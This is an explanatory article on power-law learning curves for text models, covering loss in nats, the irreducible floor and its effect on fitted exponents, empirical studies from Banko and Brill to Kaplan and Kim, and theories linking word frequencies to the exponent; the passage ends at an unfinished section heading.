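# Power-law learning curves for text models: recognising the power-law region and how many words it takes to reach it

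## What a learning curve for a text model shows

A text model, or language model, is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage of text. It learns those probabilities from a corpus, a large collection of writing, and its predictions about text outside the corpus usually improve as the corpus grows. A learning curve shows this improvement by plotting the model's error on unseen text against the amount of training text. Over a wide range of sizes, the error falls roughly as a power of the amount of text, so each doubling of the data removes about the same percentage of the error. Researchers can therefore train a few models on small samples, measure how steeply the error falls, and forecast the error for a far larger corpus. But this pattern begins only above a certain amount of data, and small samples may fall below it.

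### Loss and tokens

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and the full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

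The usual measure of error is the loss. For each token in the unseen text, take the probability p that the model gave it, take the natural logarithm, average over all n tokens and reverse the sign:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p

Hestness, Narang and colleagues reported losses of this kind for the word and character models they trained at the Chinese company Baidu (*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). The losses are in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits, and a lower loss is better.

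Raising e to the power of the loss gives a number that is easier to picture. A later paper from the same group, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, put the best word models of the time at 3.37 nats per word. Since e^3.37 is about 29, such a model did as well as one choosing among 29 equally likely words at every step. A model that has learned nothing and guesses uniformly over V tokens gives each a probability of 1/V, so its loss is ln V, the uninformed baseline. This baseline is 9.21 nats for the 10,004-word vocabulary of the 2017 word models, 4.58 nats for the 98 symbols of the character models, and 10.82 nats for the 50,257-token vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2, which many later studies kept. A loss of 4.5 nats per token would therefore be respectable with GPT-2's vocabulary but barely better than uniform guessing for the character models.

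### Learning curves and training curves

Many researchers use "learning curve" for two different graphs, as Viering and Loog (2021) note in *The Shape of Learning Curves*. One plots performance on new data against the size of the training set, and the other plots performance against the number of training steps or epochs (full passes through the training set). Viering and Loog call the first a learning curve and the second a training curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use "learning curve" for loss plotted against training steps. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) adds computing budget as another possible horizontal axis and attributes confusion over terms to the use of different axes. From here on, a learning curve always has the amount of distinct training text on its horizontal axis, and each of its points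 comes from a separately trained model.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, produced both kinds of graph in one set of experiments. They trained an 85-million-parameter model on each of ten subsets of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The subsets ranged from 10 million to 100 million tokens. In each run, the loss on unseen text fell, reached its lowest value after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, and then rose again while the loss on the training text kept falling. Those U-shaped graphs are training curves. Plotting the lowest loss for each subset against the subset's size gives ten points on one learning curve.

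The lowest loss is the right one to take because the curve should reflect what the data can yield, and a run that went on too long would hide that. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, write the quantity as

L*(D) = min over H of L(A(D, H))

where D is the number of tokens, A is the training routine and H stands for everything the experimenter may choose, such as model size, number of epochs and learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). In practice nobody searches all of H. Yang and colleagues held the model size fixed across their ten subsets. Hestness and colleagues searched for the best model size at each subset and called the result a composite learning curve.

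Training once on the whole corpus and recording the loss at intermediate points takes much less compute than training a separate model for each dataset size, but the intermediate losses are too high. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The learning rate normally shrinks on a schedule that ends with the run, and models do best when that schedule matches the amount of data. Partway through a run planned for 130 billion tokens, the loss is therefore higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there. A learning curve drawn from these losses makes small datasets look worse than they are, so it is too steep.

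### The power law and its straight line

The simplest formula for the curve is the pure power law:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^β

Here β is the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls, and D_c is a constant that sets how high the curve lies. Kaplan and colleagues fitted β = 0.095 and D_c = 5.4 × 10^13 tokens. Read literally, D_c is the dataset size at which the loss would reach 1 nat per token. But its value depends on how the software splits the text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to it.

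Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln L = β ln D_c − β ln D

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −β when ln D is on the horizontal axis and ln L is on the vertical axis. Researchers therefore draw learning curves on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

Doubling the data multiplies the loss by L(2D)/L(D) = 2^(−β). This factor doesn't depend on D or D_c, so the proportional gain is the same at a million tokens as at a billion. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. The table gives the results for the exponent Hestness and colleagues measured for word models (0.066, or 0.0656 before rounding), for Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095, and for the 0.5 that much of the older theory predicts.

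| Exponent β | Fall in loss per doubling of data | Fall in loss per tenfold increase | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.066 | 4.4% | 14% | about 39,000 times as much |
| 0.095 | 6.4% | 20% | about 1,500 times as much |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% | 4 times as much |

The data needed to halve the loss depends on 1/β, so when β is small, even a slight change in it has a large effect. Raising β from 0.066 to 0.095 increases the loss reduction from each doubling of the data by only two percentage points, but it cuts the data needed to halve the loss by a factor of 26.

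The same arithmetic can be reversed to calculate an exponent from two measurements. If the loss is 4.00 nats at one subset size and 3.82 at twice that size, the local slope is log2(4.00/3.82), or about 0.066. If the curve is a true power law, every pair of neighbouring sizes gives the same local slope.

### Why a floor bends the line

The pure power law heads towards zero loss, and real text does not allow that. Many words could follow "she opened the", and even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability among them. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their own data but accepted that it must come, because natural language has non-zero entropy (the average unpredictability that no model can remove). The remedy is to add a floor E, the irreducible loss:

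L(D) = E + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues used this form with an additional term, A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. They interpreted E as the entropy of natural text. For a very large model, the additional term becomes negligible, leaving the formula above.

This curve is not straight on log-log axes, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. Its slope at any point is −β(L − E)/L. While the loss L is far above the floor E, (L − E)/L is close to 1 and the slope is close to −β. As the loss approaches E, the fraction shrinks and the curve flattens. The excess L − E does give a straight line, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, plots that instead.

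The bend is large at realistic sizes. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the data of Hoffmann and colleagues and obtained E = 1.82, B = 2,144 and β = 0.367. Leaving out the model-size term, those values imply the following:

| Training tokens | Loss (nats per token) | Excess over the floor | Local slope to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
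| 1 billion | 2.88 | 1.06 | 0.125 |
| 10 billion | 2.27 | 0.46 | 0.067 |
| 100 billion | 2.01 | 0.20 | 0.032 |

The exponent is 0.367 in every row, but a straight line fitted to the raw losses near 10 billion tokens would give 0.07. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can easily make exponents look less than half their true size. Exponents fitted with and without a floor are different quantities, so comparing them directly is a mistake. The percentages in the earlier table apply to the whole loss when the exponent was fitted without a floor, and only to the excess above the floor when it was fitted with one. Yang and colleagues report an exponent of 0.169 for their ten subsets, fitted with a floor of 1.25 nats, so each doubling removes about 11% of the excess and a smaller share of the total loss.

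Subtracting E before fitting a line requires an extremely accurate value of E, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out. At 100 billion tokens in the table, setting E too high by 0.1 nats would halve the apparent excess. There is no standard value of E to look up. It is usually estimated in the same fit as the exponent, and published values differ widely, partly because corpora and vocabularies differ.

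### Three regions

Hestness and colleagues (2017) sketched the learning curve in three regions, and their names for them are still used. The small-data region is on the left, where the training set holds too little for the model to do better than guessing. The power-law region is in the middle, where one exponent describes the fall in error. The irreducible error region is on the right, where the curve levels off at the floor.

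The evidence for the sketch was uneven. The middle part rested on measurements in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The clearest evidence for the left-hand part came from models sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. With fewer than about 25 pictures per class, their loss was no better than the uninformed baseline of ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats. The right-hand part had been observed only in toy problems, and none of the measurements in real applications had reached it.

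Real curves also bend gradually between regions. The formula with a floor describes the flattening on the right reasonably well, so a single β can describe data on both sides of that boundary. It doesn't describe the transition on the left, because both formulas send the loss to infinity as D approaches zero, whereas the loss of a sensibly trained model starts near the baseline. Villalobos (2023) reviewed dozens of papers for the research group Epoch AI in *Scaling laws literature review* and concluded that a basic power law fits the middle region but neither of the transitions. It therefore helps to count every size at which the slope is still changing as "small-data", even if the model already beats guessing. The onset size, which is the smallest size from which the power law holds, depends on the model, corpus and training procedure.

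### Words and tokens

People tend to ask about the onset in words, while most recent studies count tokens. WebText2, the collection of web pages that Kaplan and colleagues used, contains 16.2 billion words as counted by wc, a standard utility that treats anything between spaces as a word. Their tokenizer turned the same text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word, with an average of 4.3 characters per token. At this rate, 100 million tokens are about 71 million words, and 100 million words are about 141 million tokens or 600 million characters. These ratios are specific to that tokenizer on mostly English web text. In the word models of 2017, each token was a word, but all words outside the 10,000 most frequent were replaced by the same "unknown" symbol.

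Losses need converting as well. The total number of nats for a passage stays the same however one counts its parts, so a loss of 3.0 nats per token is about 4.2 nats per word. The exponent of a pure power law survives the change of unit. If r is the number of tokens per word, the loss per word is r times larger and the dataset size in words is r times smaller, which gives

L_word = r^(1−β) × (D_c/D_word)^β

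Restating the results of one set of models in different units shifts the line on log-log axes but keeps its slope. Training new models on a different kind of token can change the exponent, and therefore the slope. The character models of 2017 had a steeper curve than the word models.

### Forecasts from the wrong part of the curve

Estimates of how much text a model needs depend heavily on the slope of its learning curve, as the 2019 paper by Hestness and colleagues illustrates. Their word models had a loss of 3.37 nats when trained on 768 million words, and they estimated how much text would lower it to 2.48. Under a pure power law with slope β, this takes (3.37/2.48)^(1/β) times as much text. They measured β = 0.066, which gave about 100 times as much, or 77 billion words. A β of 0.095 would have given about 19 billion words, and a β of 0.05 about 350 billion.

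An error of that size is easy to make with subsets outside the power-law region. Where the loss is still near the baseline, the local slope is close to zero, so more data looks almost useless. Near the floor, a slope measured earlier overstates the gains from more data. The 2019 forecast may have this second problem. Its target loss of 2.48 was chosen because it lay near estimated lower bounds on the entropy of English, so the target may be close to the floor, which the forecast's formula leaves out. If the floor for that corpus is above 2.48, no amount of text will bring the loss down to the target.

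A poor loss does not prove that a dataset is too small. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues found that a badly tuned or badly initialised model can remain at the level of guessing even when it has enough data for the power law. They advised great care in choosing a "large enough" training set, but left the method for doing so to future work.

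## The evidence that loss falls as a power of dataset size

Few teams have measured how a text model's error changes as its training text grows a hundredfold or more, because each point on the curve takes at least one training run and usually a search over many. The teams that have done it agree that the error falls smoothly over the whole range. Their published exponents range from 0.07 to 0.24, and much of the difference comes from the formulas they fitted.

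### Word disambiguation with up to a billion words

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) of Microsoft Research made an early measurement on this scale. They wanted to build a better grammar checker. Their programs had to pick the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the correct answers, yet researchers were still training on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They trained four simple learning programs on growing samples of this text and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text.

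Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of words, was still climbing at a billion words. Banko and Brill described the curves as "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in text added about the same number of percentage points. A power law is slightly different, because each tenfold increase would remove the same percentage of the remaining errors. They fitted no exponent, but they gave accuracies at both ends of the range for two of the word sets. Between a million and a billion words, the error rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2% on "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% on "among" and "between". Power laws through those end points would have exponents of 0.16 and 0.09. For "among" and "between", a power law and a log-linear curve with the same ends never differ by more than about 0.6 of a percentage point, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. Hestness and colleagues later judged from the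 same plots that the average error appeared to follow a power law.

A companion paper by Banko and Brill, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, shows that a short learning curve can mislead. Plotted on ordinary axes up to a million words, one program's accuracy seemed to be levelling off, as if more text would add little. The paper also examined a sample of the errors the program still made after a billion words. In 57% of them, the useful clue was a word that had never appeared in the training text, so more text could help. Another 42% would remain however much text was added, because the nearby words the program looked at did not settle the answer. These errors set a minimum error rate for that program, though one that read more of the sentence might do better.

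### Word and character models in 2017

Hestness and colleagues measured the loss itself, whereas Banko and Brill counted wrong choices. They used the Billion Word corpus, a public collection of about 768 million words by their later count. Most of their word models were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and carries information forward from earlier tokens. They also tried recurrent highway networks, which do several steps of processing between one word and the next. The training samples ranged from 0.1% to 40% of the corpus, or about 0.8 million to 310 million words, and the team searched for the best model size for each sample size.

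The losses followed a pure power law with an exponent of 0.0656, plus or minus 1%. With the constants Hestness and colleagues published in 2019, the fitted loss falls from 5.3 nats per word at the smallest sample to 3.6 at the largest. A 400-fold increase in text therefore cut the loss by about a third.

For the character models, they used recurrent highway networks and smaller samples, from 0.01% to 4% of the corpus, or roughly 350,000 to 140 million characters. The largest sample held only about 31 million words. The exponent was 0.0936 with stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting a network's parameters, and 0.0954 with Adam, a more elaborate method.

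The losses began to drift above the trend at 10% of the corpus for word models and 2% for character models. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of bad tuning and searched more settings. Larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the retuned word models ended up on the line or just above it. Retuning is legitimate, since a learning curve should show the best loss achievable at each dataset size. But they searched hardest where the losses were above the trend. An equally hard search at the small sizes might have lowered those losses too, which would make the true curve a little flatter than the published one.

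In 2019, Hestness and colleagues forecast that word models would need 77 billion words to cut their loss by 26% and reach the target. For character models, they forecast that a 46% cut, from 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character, would take 971 times as much text, or 3.4 trillion characters. That is about 750 billion words, ten times the forecast for word models, mainly because the target cut in loss was larger.

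The figure of 971 comes from rounding the exponent to 0.09. The team's measured exponent of 0.0936 gives 745, and 0.0954 gives 658, so the rounding changed the forecast by hundreds of times the size of the existing corpus. Neither this forecast nor the one for word models includes the floor, so both are better read as lower limits on the text needed.

### One large transformer on fixed subsets

By 2020 the leading text models were transformers, networks in which each token can draw directly on the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues trained one transformer design, with 36 layers and about 708 million parameters not counting its vocabulary tables, on fixed subsets of WebText2. They ended each run when the loss on test text stopped falling, and found that a pure power law with an exponent of 0.095 fitted the results.

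The datasets in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, about ten doublings, but the paper claims that the data law holds over only a little more than two orders of magnitude, or about seven doublings. Its formula for model size suggests that a single model could not have followed the law much further. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.44 nats for a transformer of the size used to measure the data law, given unlimited data, and the data law reaches 2.44 at about 4.5 billion tokens. Beyond that point, the model's size would keep its loss above what the data law predicts, however much text it was trained on.

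Kaplan and colleagues got a data exponent of 0.103 when they fitted model size and dataset size together, though the fit failed at the smallest subset. The two values differ by less than 10%, but halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much text with an exponent of 0.095 and about 840 times as much with 0.103. They also used the same amount of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, for every dataset size. This probably hurt the small subsets most, which would make the curve too steep.

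### What 200 million tokens can yield

To address that weakness, Kim and colleagues at Stanford set out to measure L*(D), the lowest loss that a given amount of text can yield with unlimited computing power. Their main experiment used 200 million tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web text, and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their largest model was 140 times the size recommended by the usual rule for saving compute, which is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 10 million parameters for that much text.

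They began with the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model, but both measures stopped working. After too many passes through the text, a 300-million-parameter model overfitted, so its loss on new text rose while it kept improving on the training text. Larger models helped little, even when the team retuned the number of passes and the learning rate for each size. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

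The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a steady pull on the parameters towards zero that discourages the model from memorising its training text. Most developers set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes, changing one setting at a time until no single change lowered the loss. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next, and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. Larger models were now reliably better. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the losses fitted

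L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

so an unlimited model trained this way would reach 3.43 nats on the same 200 million tokens.

The researchers lowered the loss further with ensembles. They trained several models separately on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of training examples, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat 3.43, the loss that a single model of unlimited size would reach. With an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, the limit was 3.34. It fell to 3.27 when each model trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay, which makes the models worse individually but better together. Letting the models also grow without limit gave 3.17. Kim and colleagues suggest, following earlier theory, that ensembles help because each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the text,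 and separate models learn different ones.

The figures of 3.43 and 3.17 are extrapolations, but models that Kim and colleagues actually trained achieved most of the improvement. At 200 million tokens, the standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match the single 1.4-billion-parameter model with tuned weight decay, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five such models. To match the two extrapolated limits, it would need 2.29 and 5.17 times as much. Keeping the gains does not require a huge model, either. The team had an ensemble of eight models generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. That model reached a loss of 3.36 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone.

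Kim and colleagues repeated the work at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a learning curve to each recipe, using a power law with a floor. All three exponents lay between 0.23 and 0.24, and all three floors between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. The points differ in quality. Those for the standard recipe are losses of trained models, but those for the tuned recipe are extrapolations to unlimited model size, and those for the ensembles are extrapolations from other extrapolations. Each curve also has three parameters fitted to only four points. The researchers themselves call the limits rough estimates.

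### Other recent curves

Most published data exponents for language models come from a different kind of experiment, and are fitted with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that this formula assumes the model sees every piece of text exactly once. Dataset size and length of training then rise together, so a model given a small dataset also gets less training, and repeating the text would have lowered its loss. Exponents from such fits, including the 0.367 that Barkeshli and colleagues obtained, therefore tend to overstate how quickly loss falls as the amount of distinct text grows.

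Recent experiments that vary the amount of distinct text separately from training length support the same general shape, including Yang and colleagues' ten subsets, described earlier. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), a transformer trained on growing samples of TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, followed a power law whose exponent was consistent with one predicted from the text alone. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Their lowest achievable loss also kept falling as the amount of unique text grew, even though every model eventually overfitted. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) covers the largest range, with more than 110 runs on 1 billion to 300 billion tokens, though its aim was to explain the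 power law from the times at which models learn individual tokens.

The table sets out the measurements that give an exponent for distinct text, with Banko and Brill's for comparison.

| Study | Models | Training text | Doublings | Floor in formula | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill | Simple classifiers (error rate, not loss) | 1 million to 1 billion words | 10 | No formula fitted | 0.09 and 0.16, from end points for two word sets |
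| Hestness and colleagues, words | Recurrent networks, best size for each sample | 0.8 million to 310 million words | 8.6 | None | 0.066 |
| Hestness and colleagues, characters | Recurrent networks, best size for each sample | 0.35 million to 140 million characters | 8.6 | None | 0.094 to 0.095 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | One transformer, 708 million parameters | Over two orders of magnitude, within 22 million to 23 billion tokens | About 7 | None | 0.095 |
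| Kim and colleagues | Transformers and ensembles, three recipes | 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens | 3 | 1.89 to 1.96 nats | 0.23 to 0.24 |
| Yang and colleagues | One transformer, 85 million parameters | 10 million to 100 million tokens | 3.3 | 1.25 nats | 0.169 |

### How the floor changes the exponent

Kim and colleagues' exponents in the last column describe only the loss above the floor. Their models' total loss therefore doesn't fall more than twice as fast as Kaplan and colleagues', even though the exponents are more than twice as large.

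With the standard recipe, the loss at 200 million tokens is 3.75. The midpoints of the published ranges are a floor of 1.92 and an exponent of 0.235, which give losses of about 3.47, 3.24 and 3.04 at the next three sizes. The local slopes of the whole loss are then 0.110, 0.100 and 0.091. Their average, 0.10, is close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured on other web text, so the two studies would have seemed to agree if Kim and colleagues had left out the floor.

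The translation models of Hestness and colleagues show the same effect within a single paper. The learning curves of two fixed-size models had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 when fitted with a constant for the error that remains once a model has run out of capacity. The curve through the best model at each dataset size, fitted without a constant, had an exponent of 0.128.

The next table tests how firmly the data fix the floor. Each row assumes a different floor and uses the exponent that makes the formula match the losses at 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens on the curve just reconstructed for the standard recipe.

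| Assumed floor (nats) | Exponent | Largest miss at 400 and 800 million tokens (nats) | Forecast loss at 100 billion tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 2.01 |
| 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.013 | 2.18 |
| 1.92 | 0.235 | 0 | 2.34 |
| 2.30 | 0.32 | 0.015 | 2.50 |

Within the measured range, all the formulas stay within about 0.02 nats of the reconstructed curve and about 0.04 nats of each other. Repeated runs of the same model with different random seeds varied by about 0.008 nats, and the extrapolated limits varied by up to 0.02. So the evidence for a floor near 1.9, rather than 1.25 or 2.3, is a bend in the curve not much bigger than the noise. With Yang and colleagues' floor of 1.25, this curve would have an exponent of 0.16, close to their 0.169. The two studies may differ mainly in where the fitting procedure happened to put the floor, but the forecasts at 100 billion tokens are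 half a nat apart.

The slope can be measured more accurately over more doublings of the dataset, but the recent studies that fit a floor cover only about three. Over three doublings, a 1% error in the loss at one end moves the measured slope by 0.005. Over the 8.6 doublings of the 2017 models, the same error moves it by less than 0.002. Even the long curves cover a narrow range of losses, because the exponents are small. The word models' loss fell by a third, and under Kaplan and colleagues' law, loss falls by about 35% over two orders of magnitude. These results are good evidence that loss declines smoothly and predictably over the sizes measured, but much weaker evidence that it follows a power law exactly or will continue to do so far beyond those sizes.

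### Whether better models change the slope

Hestness and colleagues concluded from their measurements that better model designs and training methods shift the learning curve down but do not change its exponent. If so, a researcher can compare two designs on a small sample and expect the better one to remain better on a large sample, provided the small sample is already in the power-law region.

Their language models mostly support this. Going from two layers to four made the LSTMs about 1.5% worse at every size without changing the slope. Adam lowered the character models' losses by about 5% and changed the exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. The recurrent highway networks are weaker evidence, because the main text describes their learning curves as nearly identical to those of the LSTMs, but the appendix lists an exponent of 0.070 for them and 0.066 for the LSTMs. Across the 400-fold range,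 that difference would change the loss by about 2.5%, more than the extra layers did. Halving the loss would then take about 20,000 times as much text instead of 39,000. The paper does not give enough detail about noise to show whether the difference is real.

Banko and Brill's programs broke the rule. One of them counted which words had appeared immediately before and after each choice. In Banko and Brill's companion paper, it was among the best of five programs at a million words and the worst at a billion. A program that sees only two neighbouring words probably reaches its floor early, so the crossing may be due more to different floors than to different exponents. Whatever the cause, anyone who chose between the programs by comparing them on the small corpus would have picked the wrong one.

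The three recipes of Kim and colleagues offer the best modern test, and the result depends on whether one measures the whole loss or only the excess above the floor. The exponents for the excess are almost equal, so a better recipe multiplies the excess by a constant. Since the excess is A/D^α, this is equivalent to multiplying the amount of data by (A₁/A₂)^(1/α), where A₁ belongs to the worse recipe and A₂ to the better. On this reading, using the best ensembles is equivalent to having about five times as much text at any dataset size. With the same middle values for floor and exponent, the local slope of the whole loss falls from 0.110 to 0.091 for the standard recipe and from 0.088 to 0.071 for the ensembles. The better recipe has the flatter curve because the floor makes up more of its loss.

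The original claim therefore cannot be exactly right for the whole loss. A model that was 5% better at every dataset size would eventually have a loss 5% below the floor, which is set by the text and which no model can beat. The claim may hold for the excess loss, but three recipes with four dataset sizes each are weak evidence for it. In a 2023 review of the wider literature, Villalobos likewise concluded that how loss scales is relatively independent of architecture and settings, with some exceptions such as the learning rate schedule.

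The rise in exponent from 0.066 for LSTMs to 0.095 for a transformer does not prove that transformers learn faster from data, because the corpus, vocabulary and kind of token changed along with the architecture. Kaplan and colleagues trained both LSTMs and transformers on WebText2, but they compared how the models improved with more parameters, not with more text. In the 2017 experiments, the clearest change in slope came from changing the text units. Predicting characters gave an exponent over 40% larger than predicting words on the same corpus.

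Changing which examples the model sees may matter more than changing the model. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that altered the exponent and suggested looking at how researchers filter or augment their data. By Villalobos's account, Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that for some tasks, keeping only the most useful examples, a method called data pruning, can make loss fall exponentially with dataset size, which is faster than any power law. An exponent measured on random samples of a corpus therefore doesn't show how fast loss could fall with better-chosen examples.

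## Why text produces a power law

Classical learning theory predicts that a learning curve has an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but researchers have measured much smaller exponents for text, from 0.07 to 0.24, which means that error falls more slowly than predicted. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues could not explain the gap and called for new theory. Most explanations proposed since then attribute the slow fall to the text itself, either to its many rare words and facts or to the weak statistical links between distant words. But in one set of experiments, researchers also found power-law learning curves for data with no such structure.

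### What coin flips predict

In an appendix, Hestness and colleagues worked out the learning curve for a very simple problem: estimating the chance of heads for a fair coin by taking the share of heads so far. After two flips, the estimate is exactly right half the time. The other half of the time it is 0 or 1, which is off by 0.5, so the average error is 0.25. Averaging over every possible sequence of D flips gives, for large D,

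average error ≈ 1/√(2πD)

This is about 0.040 after 100 flips and 0.020 after 400. Four times as much data halves the error, so the exponent is 0.5.

Loss in nats falls faster, because a small error in a probability adds to the loss in proportion to the square of the error. For a choice among V outcomes, Barkeshli and colleagues show that counting leaves the loss about (V − 1)/(2D) nats above the floor, so the exponent is 1. The same two rates apply to almost any model with a fixed number of parameters and far more data than parameters.

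These formulas assume that every outcome turns up many times, but in text some combinations of tokens remain rare however large the corpus. Barkeshli and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent tokens in about 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They found about 130 million different pairs, of which only 33 million appeared more than five times. Their formula for learning a table of pairs by counting gives an excess loss of roughly half the number of pairs divided by D, or 16.5 million/D nats for the 33 million pairs. The formula is therefore useful only when D is much larger than 16.5 million tokens, and a table of three-token or four-token combinations would need far more.

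### Rare items

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, argued that exponents below 0.5 require data of unbounded complexity, and built a toy model to show how they could arise. The model has an endless list of items, each with a fixed answer, such as whether a given word is a noun. The learner memorises each item it meets and makes a mistake only on items it has not met. If item i has probability θ_i, the chance that it is missing from D examples and then comes up next is θ_i(1 − θ_i)^D. Adding up over all the items gives the expected error:

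error(D) = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^D

Suppose item i has probability 1/(i(i + 1)), giving probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. After 100 examples, the learner has probably met most items with a probability above 1/100, roughly the first ten. The later items have a combined probability of 1/11, so the error is about 0.09. After 10,000 examples, the learner knows roughly the first hundred items, and the rest have a combined probability of 1/101. With a hundred times as much data, the error is about a tenth as large, so the exponent is 0.5. Hutter's more careful approximation gives errors of 0.089 and 0.0089.

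In general, if the probability of the i-th most common item falls as i^(−(1+a)), the error falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). When a is smaller, rare items make up more of the data and the curve is flatter. The exponent a/(1+a) is 0.5 for a = 1, as in the example, and 0.091 for a = 0.1, which is close to the exponents researchers have found for text models when they fitted the curves without a floor.

This result depends on the heavy tail of rare items. If the data consist of m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially down the list, the error falls as 1/D. Hutter concluded that power laws are common in this model, but that most frequency distributions give an exponent of 1, which does not help explain the measurements.

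Even with a heavy tail, each item's contribution to the error falls exponentially once the learner is likely to have met it. The power law comes from adding up items with very different frequencies, because new items keep becoming the main source of error. Hutter found the power law accurate once the number of examples, D, times the probability of the most common item reached about 2, which takes about 4 examples for a = 1 and about 30 for a = 0.1.

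When the answers are noisy, the loss in this model is the sum of a floor, a term that falls as 1/D (the coin-flip rate) because the learner must estimate probabilities, and a term that falls as D^(−a/(1+a)) because some rare items are still unseen. The 1/D term shrinks faster, so the rare items soon determine the slope.

Real word frequencies fit the model less neatly. They roughly follow Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. This corresponds to a ≈ 0, so the formula would give an exponent of about zero, and such frequencies could not add up to 1 over an infinite list. Hutter tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of which appeared only once. The learning curve was close to a power law over a moderate range and then fell faster because the list of words was finite.

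Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". Its learner cannot generalise, so knowing about "cat" does not help it with "cats". The model does show that memorising rare items is enough to produce a flat power law, but the value of *a* that matches text models is chosen to fit, not derived from the word frequencies.

### From Zipf's law to a limit on the exponent

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) connects word frequencies to learning curves through two other regularities of language. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words grows as a power of the length of the text, with an exponent below 1. With an exponent of 0.8, a text twice as long has about 74% more different words. Under Hilberg's hypothesis, the total information in a text of D tokens is a constant rate times D, plus a surplus that grows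 as a power of D. Estimates from compressing texts of up to about a billion tokens give an exponent of about 0.8 for this surplus, with little difference between languages.

The surplus is the information a reader could learn once and use again. If it grows as D^0.8, the new information in each further token falls as D^0.8/D, or D^(−0.2). Training on D tokens cannot supply the new information in the text that follows, so the model's loss must stay above the floor by at least a constant times D^(−0.2). The exponent can therefore be no larger than about 0.2.

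Dębowski connects words with information through an artificial source of text called the Santa Fe process. Each token names a numbered fact and states whether it is true. Some facts come up often and others rarely, following Zipf's law, but the answer for each fact never changes, so only the first mention of a fact is a surprise. This model is nearly the same as Hutter's, and Dębowski had described it earlier.

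The 0.2 is an upper limit on the exponent, not a prediction of it. Dębowski contrasts it with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095, but they fitted that exponent without a floor, and the limit applies to the loss above the floor. Of the exponents fitted with a floor, Yang and colleagues' 0.169 is under the limit, and Kim and colleagues' 0.23 to 0.24 is slightly over it. This is only a weak contradiction, because Kim and colleagues' data do not determine the floor precisely and the estimate of 0.8 is rough.

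The derivation also depends on strong assumptions. The step from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis holds for texts that split neatly into references and independent facts, and Dębowski presents this picture of text as a mathematical abstraction of language. The limit on the exponent also assumes a bound on computing power, and Dębowski says the justification for how the proof represents that bound is fragile.

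### Whether word frequencies set the slope

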